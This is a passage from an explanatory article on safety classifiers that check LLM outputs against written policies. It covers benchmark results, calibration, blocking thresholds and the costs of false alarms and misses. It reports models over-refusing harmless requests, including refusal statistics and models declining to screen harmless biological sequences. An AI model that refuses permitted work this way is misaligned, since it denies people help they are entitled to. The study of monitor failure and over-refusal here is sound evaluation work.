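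Such a classifier is of little use for rules outside its training. *AdaGuard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026; unrelated to Capital One's paper of the same name) tested Qwen3Guard, a classifier with a fixed taxonomy of harms. Even with each policy in its prompt, Qwen3Guard still judged by its own categories. Of DynaBench's 543 conversations, 267 break a rule, and the larger version of Qwen3Guard caught six of them. It raised no false alarms, so its accuracy was 51.9%, barely more than a checker would get by releasing everything.

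A similar failure occurred with rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks by clicking and typing on websites. In *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance*, Wen, Mo and colleagues (2026) built a test set called PolicyGuardBench from 733 records of agents' actions and 2,195 written rules. One rule forbids submitting a form before filling in its mandatory fields. The set pairs records with rules, and 42.4% of its 59,997 pairs are violations.

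Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, successors to Meta's original classifier, had accuracies of 42.5% and 42.4%, about what a checker would get by always answering "violation". Llama Guard 2 scored 57.5%, about what a checker would get by never finding a violation. These classifiers were hardly using the rules. Ordinary language models with no training in moderation did better. Llama 3.1, at the same size as Llama Guard 3, scored 66.5%, and Google's Gemma 3 with 12 billion parameters scored 89.6%.

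Wen and colleagues then trained a small general model on their own pairs. Its accuracy rose from 69.0% to 90.1%, and it took 22.5 milliseconds per verdict. In a separate test that left one kind of website out of training at a time, accuracy on the omitted kind averaged 90.8%. So a small, fast checker can learn to compare behaviour with a rule, provided that its training covers this task and not just general harms. Most of its remaining errors were missed violations, often of limits that an agent exceeds gradually, such as a total budget for several purchases.

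Another language model supplied most of the labels in PolicyGuardBench. When people relabelled 287 pairs, they agreed with the original labels 89.8% of the time, so the test probably can't reliably measure scores above about 90%. The records consist of clicks and form entries, with one rule to check at a time, so the percentages are weak evidence about how well checkers handle chat responses. However, Qwen3Guard's failure on DynaBench, which does contain conversations, is consistent with them.

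### Models that read the policy each time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a policy from the operator and writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. OpenAI had already built an internal version, Safety Reasoner, by rewarding a model when its policy judgements matched those of human experts. OpenAI wanted the model to learn how to apply any policy it was given.

How the operator writes the policy affects the results. OpenAI reports reasonable output with policies of about 10,000 tokens, but its early tests suggest that 400 to 600 tokens, about a page, work best. It advises writers to avoid words such as "usually" and to state which rule wins in a conflict, as the pharmacy's rule 4 does. Adding more policies to the prompt reduces accuracy somewhat. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model checked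 each text against several policies at once and got every label right for 46.3% of the texts. The figure was 52.2% for Safety Reasoner and 43.2% for the general model gpt-5-thinking.

DynaGuard is much smaller than gpt-oss-safeguard, with four or eight billion parameters compared with 20 or 120 billion. It reads a numbered list of rules and a transcript, then returns PASS or FAIL, with a few sentences of reasoning if the operator wants them. The PASS or FAIL result doesn't identify which rule was broken, so the pharmacy would have to run DynaGuard once for each rule or extract the rule's number from the reasoning.

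Feng and colleagues' AdaGuard writes one analysis of the whole case and then lists the violated rules. The researchers wanted its verdicts to depend on the text of the policy, so they trained it on matched examples. Some keep the agent's behaviour the same and change a permission or an exception in the policy, while others keep the policy the same and change the behaviour. They also reordered and renumbered the rules so that the model couldn't learn to associate a particular position or number with a violation.

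Other checkers' verdicts do depend on the order of the rules. In *LPG*, Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026) shuffled the rules in a set of test policies. This should have made no difference, but DynaGuard's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. A pharmacy using DynaGuard could change who gets a refusal by moving rule 3 above rule 1.

Feng and colleagues tested AdaGuard on 1,000 new cases, mostly records of agents' actions, with policies of up to 100 rules. The largest version gave the right verdict 89.5% of the time and the exact set of violated rules 77.1% of the time. The figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 were 76.1% and 52.7%. GPT-5.2 missed fewer violations than AdaGuard (6.2% against 17.8%) but raised false alarms on far more of the compliant cases (41.6% against 3.2%).

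AdaGuard's accuracy dropped to 76.8% on DynaBench, a test AdaGuard's makers did not design. DynaGuard scored 80.1% on it and GPT-5.2 scored 83.1%. On Feng's cases, DynaGuard scored only 64.1%. Each specialised checker scored higher on the test that came with it than on the other's, so the pharmacy would need to try a checker on its own four rules and customers' questions before relying on a published score.

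### Is reasoning worth the wait?

Written reasoning is slow because a model produces it token by token. Li and colleagues designed their Latent Policy Guardrail, or LPG, to keep the benefit of reasoning without writing it out. At each step, a language model computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, and normally uses it to choose the next token. LPG instead passes the hidden state, after a small transformation, into the next step. Four of these steps replace a written analysis of what the user intends, and six replace a written analysis of the relevant rules. The model then writes a short verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

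LPG learns from a teacher model that writes out its reasoning in full. Training pushes LPG's hidden states at the start of the verdict towards the teacher's at the same point. Training also requires the model to reconstruct a summary of the teacher's reasoning from the compressed steps, which is meant to keep those steps tied to the user's intention and the rules. When Li and colleagues removed the hidden-state matching, accuracy fell by nearly 20 percentage points.

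LPG was compared with other checkers on GuardSet-X, a collection of policy cases, and on a harder version of DynaBench in which the rules were shuffled and some violated rules were removed.

| Checker | Accuracy on GuardSet-X | Accuracy on harder DynaBench | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, a general model, without reasoning | 75.6% | 63.1% | 0.24 seconds |
| Qwen3-4B with written reasoning | 77.3% | 65.0% | 8.38 seconds |
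| DynaGuard-4B | 81.0% | 59.5% | 0.23 seconds |
| DynaGuard-8B | 81.7% | 71.8% | 1.30 seconds |
| LPG-4B | 96.9% | 72.2% | 0.75 seconds |

LPG has a big lead on GuardSet-X partly because Li and colleagues trained it on other cases from the same collection. On the harder DynaBench, it barely beats DynaGuard-8B, though it is faster. Comparing versions of LPG is more informative. With no reasoning steps, it scored 68.1% on DynaBench. Written reasoning raised the score to 73.1% but took about 4.2 seconds. Ten compressed steps achieved most of that gain, scoring 72.2% in 0.87 seconds.

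However, nobody can read the compressed steps. LPG gives the pharmacy a rule number but no rationale, so someone would have to write a stock explanation for each rule.

Capital One's AdaGuard gives a separate verdict on each rule. To save time, it chooses to write out its reasoning first only when a rule is difficult. It checks users' messages rather than responses, but delay is a problem in checking either. Kazemi Rad and colleagues estimated how difficult each training case was from how closely three models' verdicts agreed. When the model chose to reason during training, they also had it answer without reasoning. They rewarded it most when reasoning corrected a wrong verdict and penalized it most when reasoning made a right one wrong.

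The gain from reasoning was small. On policies that were not in its training data, the model's F1 score was 86.6 without reasoning and 88.2 with reasoning on every rule. Reasoning on every rule raised the average delay across all tests from 2.6 to 11.6 seconds. Letting the model choose whether to reason also gave an F1 score of 88.2, with an average delay of 7.5 seconds. On test sets of general harms, reasoning on every rule made almost no difference.

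More reasoning can even make a checker perform worse. Kazemi Rad and colleagues ran the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard at three levels of effort. At low effort, it averaged an F1 score of 90.5 and took 8.1 seconds. At high effort, it averaged 82.0 and took 63 seconds. However, these tests mostly measure whether a model can recognize familiar kinds of harm, which may not require much reasoning. Rules that modify one another are a better test of reasoning.

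### Exceptions, conditions and invented laws

SafePyramid (June 2026) tests such rules. It comes from Zhang and colleagues at ByteDance and the University of Melbourne, a different group from the one that stress-tested OpenAI's Model Spec. They had a language model write 1,000 conversations of about 13 exchanges each, across ten areas including privacy, fraud and specialised advice. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty, for a total of 3,000 policies and 61,699 distinct rules.

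At level 0, a checker can judge each rule separately, as with the pharmacy's rules 1 to 3. The average policy has 16 rules. About half are distractors, which concern the same topic as the conversation but forbid something the chatbot didn't do.

Level 1 keeps those rules and adds about 13 more that change how they apply. Some are exceptions, like the pharmacy's rule 4. Others impose an extra duty in certain circumstances, so behaviour that would normally comply becomes a violation.

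Level 2 rewrites the policy in terms of an invented regulatory system, and the average policy has 33 rules. One such system, the "Operational Guidance Containment Protocol", defines terms such as "Contested Standing" and "Derived Data Relay". A checker can't rely on what it knows about real privacy law and has to learn the definitions from the prompt.

The main measure is the exact match. A checker succeeds on a conversation only if it returns every violated rule and no others.

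| Checker | How it received the rules | Level 0 | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole policy | 58.1% | 30.4% | 13.7% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | Whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8% | 51.5% | 12.1% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | One rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| DynaGuard-8B | One rule at a time | 6.5% | 0.0% | 0.1% |

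GPT-5.5 scored highest of the ten general models on the overall measure, which also gives credit for near misses, although Claude Opus 4.7 had more exact matches at levels 0 and 2. Newer models may well do better. GPT-5.5 refused to judge 7.9% of the cases and Claude Opus 4.7 refused 5.1%, and Zhang and colleagues left these out of the scores. A working filter has to handle every case, so its operator has to decide in advance whether to block or release a response that the checker refuses to judge.

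### How an exception reverses a judgement

In one of the privacy conversations, a user at a start-up wants to store voice recordings from people's homes without asking for consent each time. In the fifth exchange, the user asks about anonymising the recordings to avoid needing consent. The chatbot suggests distorting the voices and removing identifying data, and adds that this is "not a substitute for consent in strict regimes".

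At level 0, the reply violates rule 12, which forbids the chatbot from offering anonymisation as a way to avoid consent. The level 1 policy keeps rule 12 but adds an exception, rule 19. If the conversation has named a strict privacy law and the user later asks about anonymisation, rule 12 no longer applies, and the chatbot must describe anonymisation methods and warn that they may not replace consent. The chatbot named the fictional Euralia Privacy Act in its first reply, and this reply gives the warning, so it breaks neither rule at level 1.

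To get this right, a checker has to find the name of a law mentioned four exchanges earlier, notice that it came before the question, dismiss what looks like an obvious violation, and then check for the warning.

Rule 7, by contrast, is satisfied at level 0 but violated at level 1. It requires the chatbot to recommend a professional whenever it gives code for storing recordings, and the chatbot did so. But the level 1 policy adds requirements if the user pleads a tight deadline, including a specific warning that using the code without sorting out consent could bring penalties. The chatbot gave no such warning. Altogether, three rules that were violated at level 0 are not violated at level 1, and four others are violated only at level 1.

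A filter that only blocks would make the same decision under both policies, since the conversation violates several rules either way. The exception would affect only the explanation. But if the anonymisation reply had been the only problem, whether the user got an answer would have depended on rule 19.

### What 54% means

Matching the violated rules exactly is much harder than deciding whether to block or release. The average SafePyramid conversation violates between five and seven rules, and a checker could miss most of them and still block correctly. For an exact match, it has to find all of them and clear every rule that the conversation didn't break.

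Suppose a checker judges each rule correctly 96% of the time and its errors are independent. It would get all the rules right in 52% of cases with 16 rules (0.96^16) and 31% with 29 rules. GPT-5.5's exact-match scores at levels 0 and 1, where policies average about 16 and 29 rules, were 54.0% and 35.3%, so much of the drop could come from having more rules. With the 33 rules of level 2, the same per-rule accuracy would give 26%, twice what GPT-5.5 achieved, so the invented systems seem to make individual rules harder to judge.

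A more lenient score supports this reading. It allows a checker to miss one rule and wrongly add another in a typical case. By this measure, GPT-5.5 succeeds 84.8% of the time at level 0, 74.6% at level 1 and 44.5% at level 2.

Results on DynaBench show how much the number of violated rules matters. Judging by Feng and colleagues' figures, each violating conversation in DynaBench breaks just one rule. GPT-5.2 gave the right verdict on 83.1% of the conversations and the exact set of violated rules on 82.9%, so when it spotted a violation, it almost always named the right rule. A pharmacy that checks one response at a time against four rules has a task more like DynaBench's.

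The SafePyramid labels are also uncertain. Three language models voted on whether the conversation violated each rule, and the majority vote became the label. Experts then reviewed a random sample, agreed with the models more than 90% of the time, and removed cases they found wrong or ambiguous. The cases nobody reviewed may still contain errors. If 3% of the labels were wrong, and the errors were independent, a perfect checker would match all 16 labels in only 61% of level 0 cases.

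Someone might dispute one label in the privacy conversation. The user mentions pressure from a boss, which triggers an exception requiring the chatbot to warn that such claims need independent legal verification. The chatbot replies that "authority claims like that need verification" and then helps anyway. The models' vote labeled this warning insufficient, but a lenient reader could accept it. Zhang and colleagues did not measure how well people do on the test, so nobody knows how far the models fall short of a trained human reviewer.

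### Where the models go wrong

At level 0, most errors concern rules that the conversation gives enough evidence to decide. Zhang and colleagues traced 54% of a sample of GPT-5.5's errors on these rules to matching surface words. For example, one rule forbids the chatbot to suggest that an AI system could earn co-authorship of a paper through the amount of text it writes. The chatbot said that some people might argue for credit, but that most academic guidelines rule out an AI co-author. GPT-5.5 marked this as a violation. It found the relevant words but attributed other people's opinion to the chatbot and ignored the denial that followed. An assistant that told the dizzy man "some people halve their tablets, but you shouldn't" could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

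Models also ignore qualifications in rules. One distractor forbids "exact" deadlines for deleting biometric data, such as fingerprints. The chatbot suggested deleting it "after the event, perhaps", and GPT-5.5 counted this as an exact deadline. Such mistakes made up 58% of GPT-5.5's sampled errors on distractors.

The most common mistake with exceptions was applying one when the conversation did not meet its conditions, which accounted for 43% of the sampled errors. In one case, an exception covered users who asked only about the ethics of balancing religious freedom against child welfare, and not about practical criteria for moderating content. The user asked one ethical question, but had already requested detailed moderation steps and later asked for criteria. GPT-5.5 applied the exception based on the ethical question alone, then marked the chatbot as having broken it. The same kind of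 error can also excuse a real violation.

Some rules make another rule stricter by adding a duty. When such a rule applies and the chatbot fails the added duty, the correct answer lists the original rule, not the one that added the duty. GPT-5.5 wrongly listed the rule that added the duty about 2 times per 100 cases at level 1 and 26 times per 100 at level 2. In a conversation about guards at solar farms, it got this right under the plain policy but wrong when the same kind of rule appeared in an invented regulatory system.

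### Splitting up the work

gpt-oss-safeguard did much better when given one rule at a time. At level 1, its larger version went from 2.0% exact matches to 42.3%. In this set-up, the researchers had already gathered the parts of the policy relevant to each rule, so the checker did not have to find the exceptions itself. The improvement suggests that it could interpret most of the rules but could not keep track of 29 of them and their connections at once.

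GPT-5.5 improved at level 1, from 35.3% to 51.5%, but did slightly worse at levels 0 and 2. Judging rules separately also takes about 29 model calls per level 1 conversation instead of one. The pharmacy has only four rules, so it could do this. It would only have to attach rule 4 to rule 1 once, when it writes the policy, so that the checker always gets them together.

*PL-Guard* (2026) describes a method in which a fixed program, rather than the model, makes the connections. A language model helps turn the written policy into logical rules in advance, and people check the result. For each request and response, the system decides whether certain basic statements are true, and the program works out the consequences. In the pharmacy's case, the statements might be "the response recommends a treatment" and "the customer may have taken an overdose". The program would then apply rule 4 the same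 way every time. It would still go wrong if the system misjudged either statement, and this is the step where the errors over surface words arise.

Longer reasoning helped on SafePyramid, unlike in Capital One's tests. When Zhang and colleagues raised GPT-5.5 from its lowest effort setting to its highest, its overall score changed little at level 0 but rose by 5.5 points at level 1 and 14.5 at level 2. A model seems to gain most from extra reasoning when it has to work out how rules interact or learn new definitions, so an operator could reserve the slower setting for policies with exceptions.

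Accuracy improved further when the researchers ran models inside Codex and Claude Code, programs that let a model divide a task into steps, use tools and check its intermediate results. On a sample of 900 cases, Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 33.3% to 41.1% exact matches at level 1, but gained about one point or less at the other levels. GPT-5.4 gained about six points at level 1. Neither program had been adapted to check policies, so one built for that purpose might do better.

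These checks take both computing power and time. In some launches, OpenAI has used up to 16% of its total computing power for safety reasoning. It sometimes runs Safety Reasoner in the background, so that users get their answers quickly and OpenAI can still step in if the slower check finds a violation.

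## Choosing when to block: the cost of false alarms and misses

Every checker makes mistakes when applying written rules, so the pharmacy has to decide which mistakes it would rather have. It can use a simple rule to choose, but only if it can put a number on how bad each kind of error is and the checker's score is a real probability.

### The blocking rule

Suppose a checker reports a probability p that a response violates the policy. Call the cost of a false alarm C_FP and the cost of a miss C_FN. If the filter blocks the response, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, so blocking costs (1 − p) × C_FP on average. If it releases the response, it is wrong with probability p, so releasing costs p × C_FN on average. Blocking is cheaper when

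p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP ÷ (C_FP + C_FN)

If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the filter should block any response that is more than 50% likely to be harmful. If a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 ÷ 1,001, or about 0.1%, so the filter should block even a response that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

The pharmacy's checker gave the dose answer 0.97, the overdose answer 0.70, the ulcer answer 0.55 and the ibuprofen answer 0.02. If those scores are probabilities, a threshold of 0.001 blocks all four, including the plain description of ibuprofen. If a false alarm is as bad as a miss, the threshold is 0.5, which blocks only the first three.

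The harm from a wrong decision can also differ from one response to the next. A customer who can't get a description of ibuprofen can read the packet, but withholding the overdose warning could lead to a death. If wrongly blocking that warning is three times as bad as releasing a violation, the threshold for blocking it rises to 75%. The warning's score of 0.70 is below that, so the filter releases it. A filter with a single threshold can't make this adjustment, which is another reason to write the emergency exception into the policy.

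Nobody knows exactly how bad a false alarm or a miss is, and developers often choose a refusal rate instead of estimating this. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper from Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of several classifiers so that each would refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat. This method only requires the checker to rank responses from most to least suspicious, so the scores don't have to be probabilities. The chosen rate still implies a judgment about how bad a miss is relative to a false alarm. If the least suspicious response that a filter blocks has one chance in 500 of being a violation, the filter's developers are acting as if a miss were 499 times as bad as a false alarm.

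### Whether a score is a probability

A checker is calibrated if its scores match how often violations occur, so that 70% of the responses it scores at 0.7 are violations. Most checkers built on language models don't output a probability directly, as *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) points out. Researchers usually derive one from how likely the model is to write "unsafe" rather than "safe". To measure calibration, they group the verdicts by confidence, find the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. This average is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated checker.

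Current checkers vary a lot in how well calibrated they are. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?*, Na (2026) tested ResponseGuard, a checker for answers about text and images that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning. Its calibration error was 4.3%, and rescaling all the scores by one constant cut this to 1.5%. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) compared their own checker, LLaDA-Guard, with a dozen others. LLaDA-Guard had the lowest average calibration error, at 8.75%. Qwen3Guard was the best at ranking harmful text above harmless text, but its calibration error was 13.84%, and it was more often wrong while more than 90% confident.

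An average error of a few percentage points in a checker's risk estimates hardly matters when the blocking threshold is 50%, but it could lead to serious mistakes when the threshold is 0.1%. The checker could give an estimate of 0.1% for responses whose true risk is 1% without noticeably raising its average error.

Written reasoning can make the scores less useful even when it makes the verdicts more accurate. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-billion-parameter language model to check safety. With reasoning and the default threshold, the model caught 76.9% of unsafe texts and raised false alarms on 15.3% of safe ones. With the threshold set to allow only 1% false alarms, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts with reasoning and 40.0% without.

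The reasoning had pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, so a wrong verdict looked as certain as a right one. For one harmless request, the estimated probability of harm climbed from 9% to 99% as the model reasoned. Na found the same problem in a different reasoning checker, where 99.8% of the scores were 0 or 1. Chegini and colleagues also tried asking models to state their confidence in words, but this worked even worse and, on several test sets, caught nothing at a 1% false-alarm rate. Combining the scores from the reasoning and non-reasoning modes recovered most of the benefits of both.

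A threshold chosen on one kind of material may also fail on another. *UniGuard* (2026) describes a checker that decides a case alone when it is confident enough and otherwise refers it to a person or a stronger model. The researchers set the threshold so that the checker would decide at least 80% of their development cases. A version trained without their calibration method then decided only 34% to 42% of cases on three unfamiliar test sets, including DynaBench. A pharmacist who expected to review a fifth of the cases would have had to review about three times as many. The share of cases decided fell substantially less for the version trained with the method.

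Even a filter that is perfectly calibrated on a test set won't stay calibrated on live traffic, because test sets contain a much higher share of violations. For example, LLaDA-Guard assumes that half of all responses are unsafe when it calculates the probability that a given response is unsafe. It bases that probability on how well a model can restore hidden words in the response when it assumes the response is unsafe, compared with when it assumes the response is safe.

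On that assumption, a score of 0.9 means that the evidence is nine times as likely to appear in a violation as in a compliant response. But if only one response in 10,000 is a violation, the odds of a violation are 9 × (1 ÷ 9,999), a probability of about 0.09%. A filter with a 1,000-to-1 cost ratio has a blocking threshold of about 0.1%, so it should release that response and start blocking at a score of about 0.91. The pharmacy needs a decent estimate of its base rate to make this conversion.

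### How many blocks are mistakes

The pharmacy also needs the base rate to work out what share of its blocks are correct. If b is the base rate, t the share of violations that the filter catches, and f the false-positive rate, then

share of blocks that are correct = (b × t) ÷ (b × t + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a filter checks a million responses, 100 of which are violations, and catches 95 of the violations. With a false-positive rate of 0.05%, it also blocks about 500 compliant responses, so 95 of its 595 blocks are correct, or 16%. With a false-positive rate of 0.38%, it blocks about 3,800 compliant responses, and only 2.4% of its blocks are correct. Both rates are realistic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports an increase of 0.38 percentage points in refusals on live traffic at Anthropic, and a later system flagged 0.05% of traffic.

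A filter can be worth running even if 97 out of every 100 blocks are false alarms. If a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm, catching 95 violations justifies up to 95,000 false alarms, and this filter has raised only 3,800. If a miss does only ten times as much harm, the 95 catches justify up to 950 false alarms. The filter with 500 false alarms is then still worth running, but the one with 3,800 does more harm than having no filter.

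Even a worthwhile filter can have its threshold set too low. Suppose the pharmacy lowered its threshold and false alarms rose from 500 to 3,800. Only five violations were getting through before, so the change could catch at most five more. If one miss is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, the extra 3,300 false alarms are justified only if the filter catches at least four of those five.

### How errors accumulate

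Even a small error rate adds up over many checks. If each of k independent checks has a false-alarm rate f, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − (1 − f)^k. A filter that checks 30 rules, each with a 1% false-alarm rate, would block 26% of compliant responses (1 − 0.99^30). Likewise, a false-alarm rate of 0.05% per exchange would affect about 1.5% of 30-exchange conversations.

Both calculations assume independence, so neither is likely to be exactly right. The same few words in the overdose warning might trip rules about treatment, self-harm and frightening language. The filter would block only 1% of compliant responses if all 30 rules went wrong on the same ones, and 30% if their mistakes never overlapped. The true figure for most policies is probably well below 26%, but an operator would have to measure it.

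A second checker helps less when it makes the same mistakes as the first. Cunningham and colleagues compared two classifiers built from language models with a probe, a very small classifier that uses the internal activity of the model it protects. The two language-model classifiers' scores were more closely correlated with each other than the probe's scores were with those of the better classifier. Pairing the probe with the better classifier stopped more attacks than pairing the two language-model classifiers, even though the probe takes almost no compute to run.

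Within a conversation, the errors tend to hit the same people repeatedly. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, took harmless requests that six models had refused and gave each one to the same model four more times. By a strict count, only 1.9% to 15.0% of the requests got a mixture of answers and refusals. More permissive ways of counting disputed replies raised this to between 21.8% and 34.5%. The exact figures are therefore uncertain, but a model that refused a request once usually refused it again.

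Those refusals came from the models themselves, but a filter that blocks a topic would probably be at least as consistent. If so, fewer than 1.5% of conversations would be affected, but the effect on those would be worse than the figure suggests. Most customers would never see a false alarm, while a nurse who repeatedly asks about overdoses might see several in a day.

False alarms also accumulate when a filter checks a single response repeatedly. When Na ran ResponseGuard after every sentence, it interrupted 95.0% of harmful answers before they finished, but also 28.5% of harmless ones. With ten independent checks per answer, a false-alarm rate of 3.3% per check would produce that total. In practice the checks aren't independent, because each one rereads everything written so far. Cunningham and colleagues smooth their probe's scores over neighbouring tokens, so that one odd word is less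 likely to stop an answer.

### Why misses are harder to count

An operator can estimate false alarms by running the filter on live traffic without blocking anything and having people read whatever it flags. In the example with a million responses, that means reading 595. The operator can also skip the reading and use the share of responses flagged as a rough estimate. Here that share is 0.06%, close to the true false-positive rate of 0.05%, because so few responses are violations.

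Misses are among the responses that the filter released. There are five in 999,405, so a reviewer sampling at random would have to read about 200,000 to expect to find one. Complaints reveal a few, but a person who wanted the forbidden answer won't report it.

Developers test filters on known violations. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent tests is (1 − m)^n, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. A filter that catches all of 100 known violations could therefore still miss up to about 3% of violations in general.

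For example, *Beyond Red-Teaming* (2026) set its threshold at the lowest score that any of 100 harmful texts received. This guarantees no misses on those texts. But if they are a random sample and the classifier hasn't trained on them, the threshold could still miss about 3% of similar texts. Showing that a filter misses fewer than 0.1% would require testing it on about 3,000 violations with no misses.

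Repeating a test gives less evidence about the miss rate than running a new one. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 15 requests that any well-behaved model should refuse, repeating each request five times. Seven models refused all 75 times, which would put each one's miss rate below about 4% if the 75 tests were independent. But if a model always treats the five copies of a request alike, it has taken only 15 independent tests, and its miss rate could be as high as 18%.

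These bounds also cover only violations like the ones in the test, and someone trying to get past a filter will look for the kinds it misses. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) therefore recommends that a policy state what error rate it tolerates, for which pattern of use and against which adversary.

### Harmless requests that sound alarming

Ordinary traffic contains few borderline cases, so researchers write harmless requests that look dangerous and count the refusals. PHTest, for example, includes a question about how to kill a mosquito. XSTest, an early set, has 250 such requests, and OR-Bench has 80,000. *FalseReject* (2025) added 16,000 in 44 categories, including 1,100 human-labelled test items.

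In August 2026, Jordan sent thousands of these requests once to each of six models, and counted a response as a refusal only when two judge models agreed. The results for Claude Opus 5 separate refusals the model wrote from requests Anthropic's classifier stopped.

| Test set | Harmless requests | Opus 5, stopped by classifier | Opus 5, refused by model | GPT-5.6 Sol, refused by model | Gemini 3.1 Pro, refused by model |
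|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 1.2% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| PHTest | 2,027 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 1.6% | 2.8% |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 17.4% | 6.2% | 9.9% | 19.3% |
| FalseReject | 1,187 | 13.0% | 15.7% | 26.3% | 27.1% |

XSTest is now too easy to reveal differences between these models. It is also too small to measure the error rates that matter in practice. If a model raises no false alarms in 250 requests, that only shows that its false alarm rate is below about 1.2%. Showing a rate below 0.05% would take about 6,000 harmless requests without a false alarm.

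The harder sets show where a system goes wrong, but they greatly overstate how often it does. A classifier that stops 13% of the requests in FalseReject would stop a much smaller share of ordinary requests, because the researchers chose requests that resemble harmful ones. The sets are good for comparing systems or versions of the same system, but a pharmacy that wants to know its own false-alarm rate needs to test the system on its own customers' questions.

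They also provide little evidence about output filters. In 7,664 requests, both harmless and harmful, Jordan recorded an output filter stopping Gemini 3.1 Pro three times and Claude Haiku 4.5 once. Nearly everything else happened before the model answered or in the answer itself. A test for output filters would need harmless responses that, like the overdose warning, contain many alarming words.

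The measured refusal rate also depends on how refusals are counted. When Jordan searched for stock refusal phrases, GPT-5 mini appeared to refuse 32.8% of all requests, but the judges put the rate at 20.9%, because the model often opens as if refusing and then answers. For Opus 5, the phrase search gave 7.0% and the judges gave 11.5%.

A low score on these sets can mean that a checker flags very little. When Lek and colleagues ran their dozen or so checkers on PHTest, WildGuard wrongly flagged 23.0% of the harmless requests, LLaDA-Guard 12.1%, and the largest version of Google's ShieldGemma only 2.0%. But ShieldGemma's default threshold was far too high for the test sets that mixed harmful and harmless text, where its average F1 was 35.7, against 84.8 for WildGuard and 84.9 for LLaDA-Guard.

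RefusalBench measures both false alarms and misses. Weidener and colleagues wrote 47 sets of protein-design requests. Each set requests the same work on three targets: an ordinary human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ, and a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. In May 2026, the 19 models tested refused between 0% and 91.5% of the harmless requests. Claude Opus 4.7 refused 76.6% and GPT-5.5 refused 57.9%, but most models refused fewer than 7%.

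Claude Opus 4.5 refused 32.9% of the harmless requests and all of the most dangerous ones. Opus 4.7 refused more than twice as many harmless requests and could not improve on the dangerous ones. The change therefore only made results on this test worse, no matter how harmful a miss would be.

The choice between Opus 4.5 and xAI's Grok 4.20 depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Grok refused only 3.0% of the harmless requests but let through 18.3% of the most dangerous ones. Weidener and colleagues rank Grok higher, using a measure that subtracts the refusal rate for harmless requests from the rate for dangerous ones and so gives the two rates equal weight. If every request in the most dangerous group counts as a violation and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, Grok is the better choice only when fewer than about one request in 600 is that dangerous. This definition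 of a violation is broad, since the researchers gave those requests a legitimate research purpose.

### Who pays for each error

False alarms affect people with legitimate questions, including some who do safety work. *BioFirewall* (2026) tested language models on screening 200 biological sequences, half standing in for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 94 sequences, 37 of them harmless, and Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89, 18 of them harmless. A laboratory relying on either model to catch dangerous designs would have had no check on nearly half the sequences.

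Refusals cause a similar problem in medicine. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*, a July 2026 study, found that refusals lowered Fable 5's raw scores below those of three other models, though it matched or beat them on the questions it answered. Of the 258 questions it failed on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the other three all answered 215 correctly. In automated research, where a model runs a chain of tools, Weidener and colleagues note that a single refusal can end the job.

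The best argument for blocking widely is that a miss may harm someone who never used the system. Sharma and colleagues built their filter to keep non-experts from getting help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. A student who is needlessly refused help with chemistry loses some time and can usually look elsewhere, but nobody can take back weapon instructions once they are released, and they could lead to thousands of victims. Even a small chance of that harm can outweigh a great many needless refusals.

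However, their account of the danger also suggests that a single miss may do less harm than this implies. They argue that a non-expert would need reliable, detailed answers to most of a long series of questions. Most of the harm would then come from methods that get past the filter repeatedly rather than from occasional random misses, and a cost ratio applied to one response at a time doesn't capture this difference well.

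Blocking widely can be dangerous too. Amer and colleagues argue that a filter may withhold a warning, a remedy, or the information people need to see that the policy itself is wrong. These losses are easy to overlook because nobody records what a customer would have done with the withheld answer. Operators also have reason to undercount them, since a bad answer can bring a lawsuit, while a refused customer may just leave. Refusing a question also protects people less than the operator might assume when other models readily answer it, as most did in RefusalBench.

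Both arguments can be right about different rules. A very low threshold makes sense for a narrow rule against help with mass-casualty weapons, because few legitimate users need the blocked material. The pharmacy's rule on medical advice needs a higher one, because a wrong refusal can injure a customer just as a wrong answer can. The pharmacy's cost ratio is probably much closer to 1 than to 1,000.

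The pharmacy could also pass doubtful answers to a pharmacist, an option the blocking rule leaves out. This is worth doing when blocking and releasing are each expected to do more harm than taking up the pharmacist's time and making the customer wait. When Na had ResponseGuard refer the half of its cases in which it was least confident, its error rate on the rest fell from 17.2% to 5.5%. The ulcer answer could wait ten minutes for a pharmacist, but the overdose warning is urgent, so the filter should release it at once.

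## Filters in public AI services and their measured error rates

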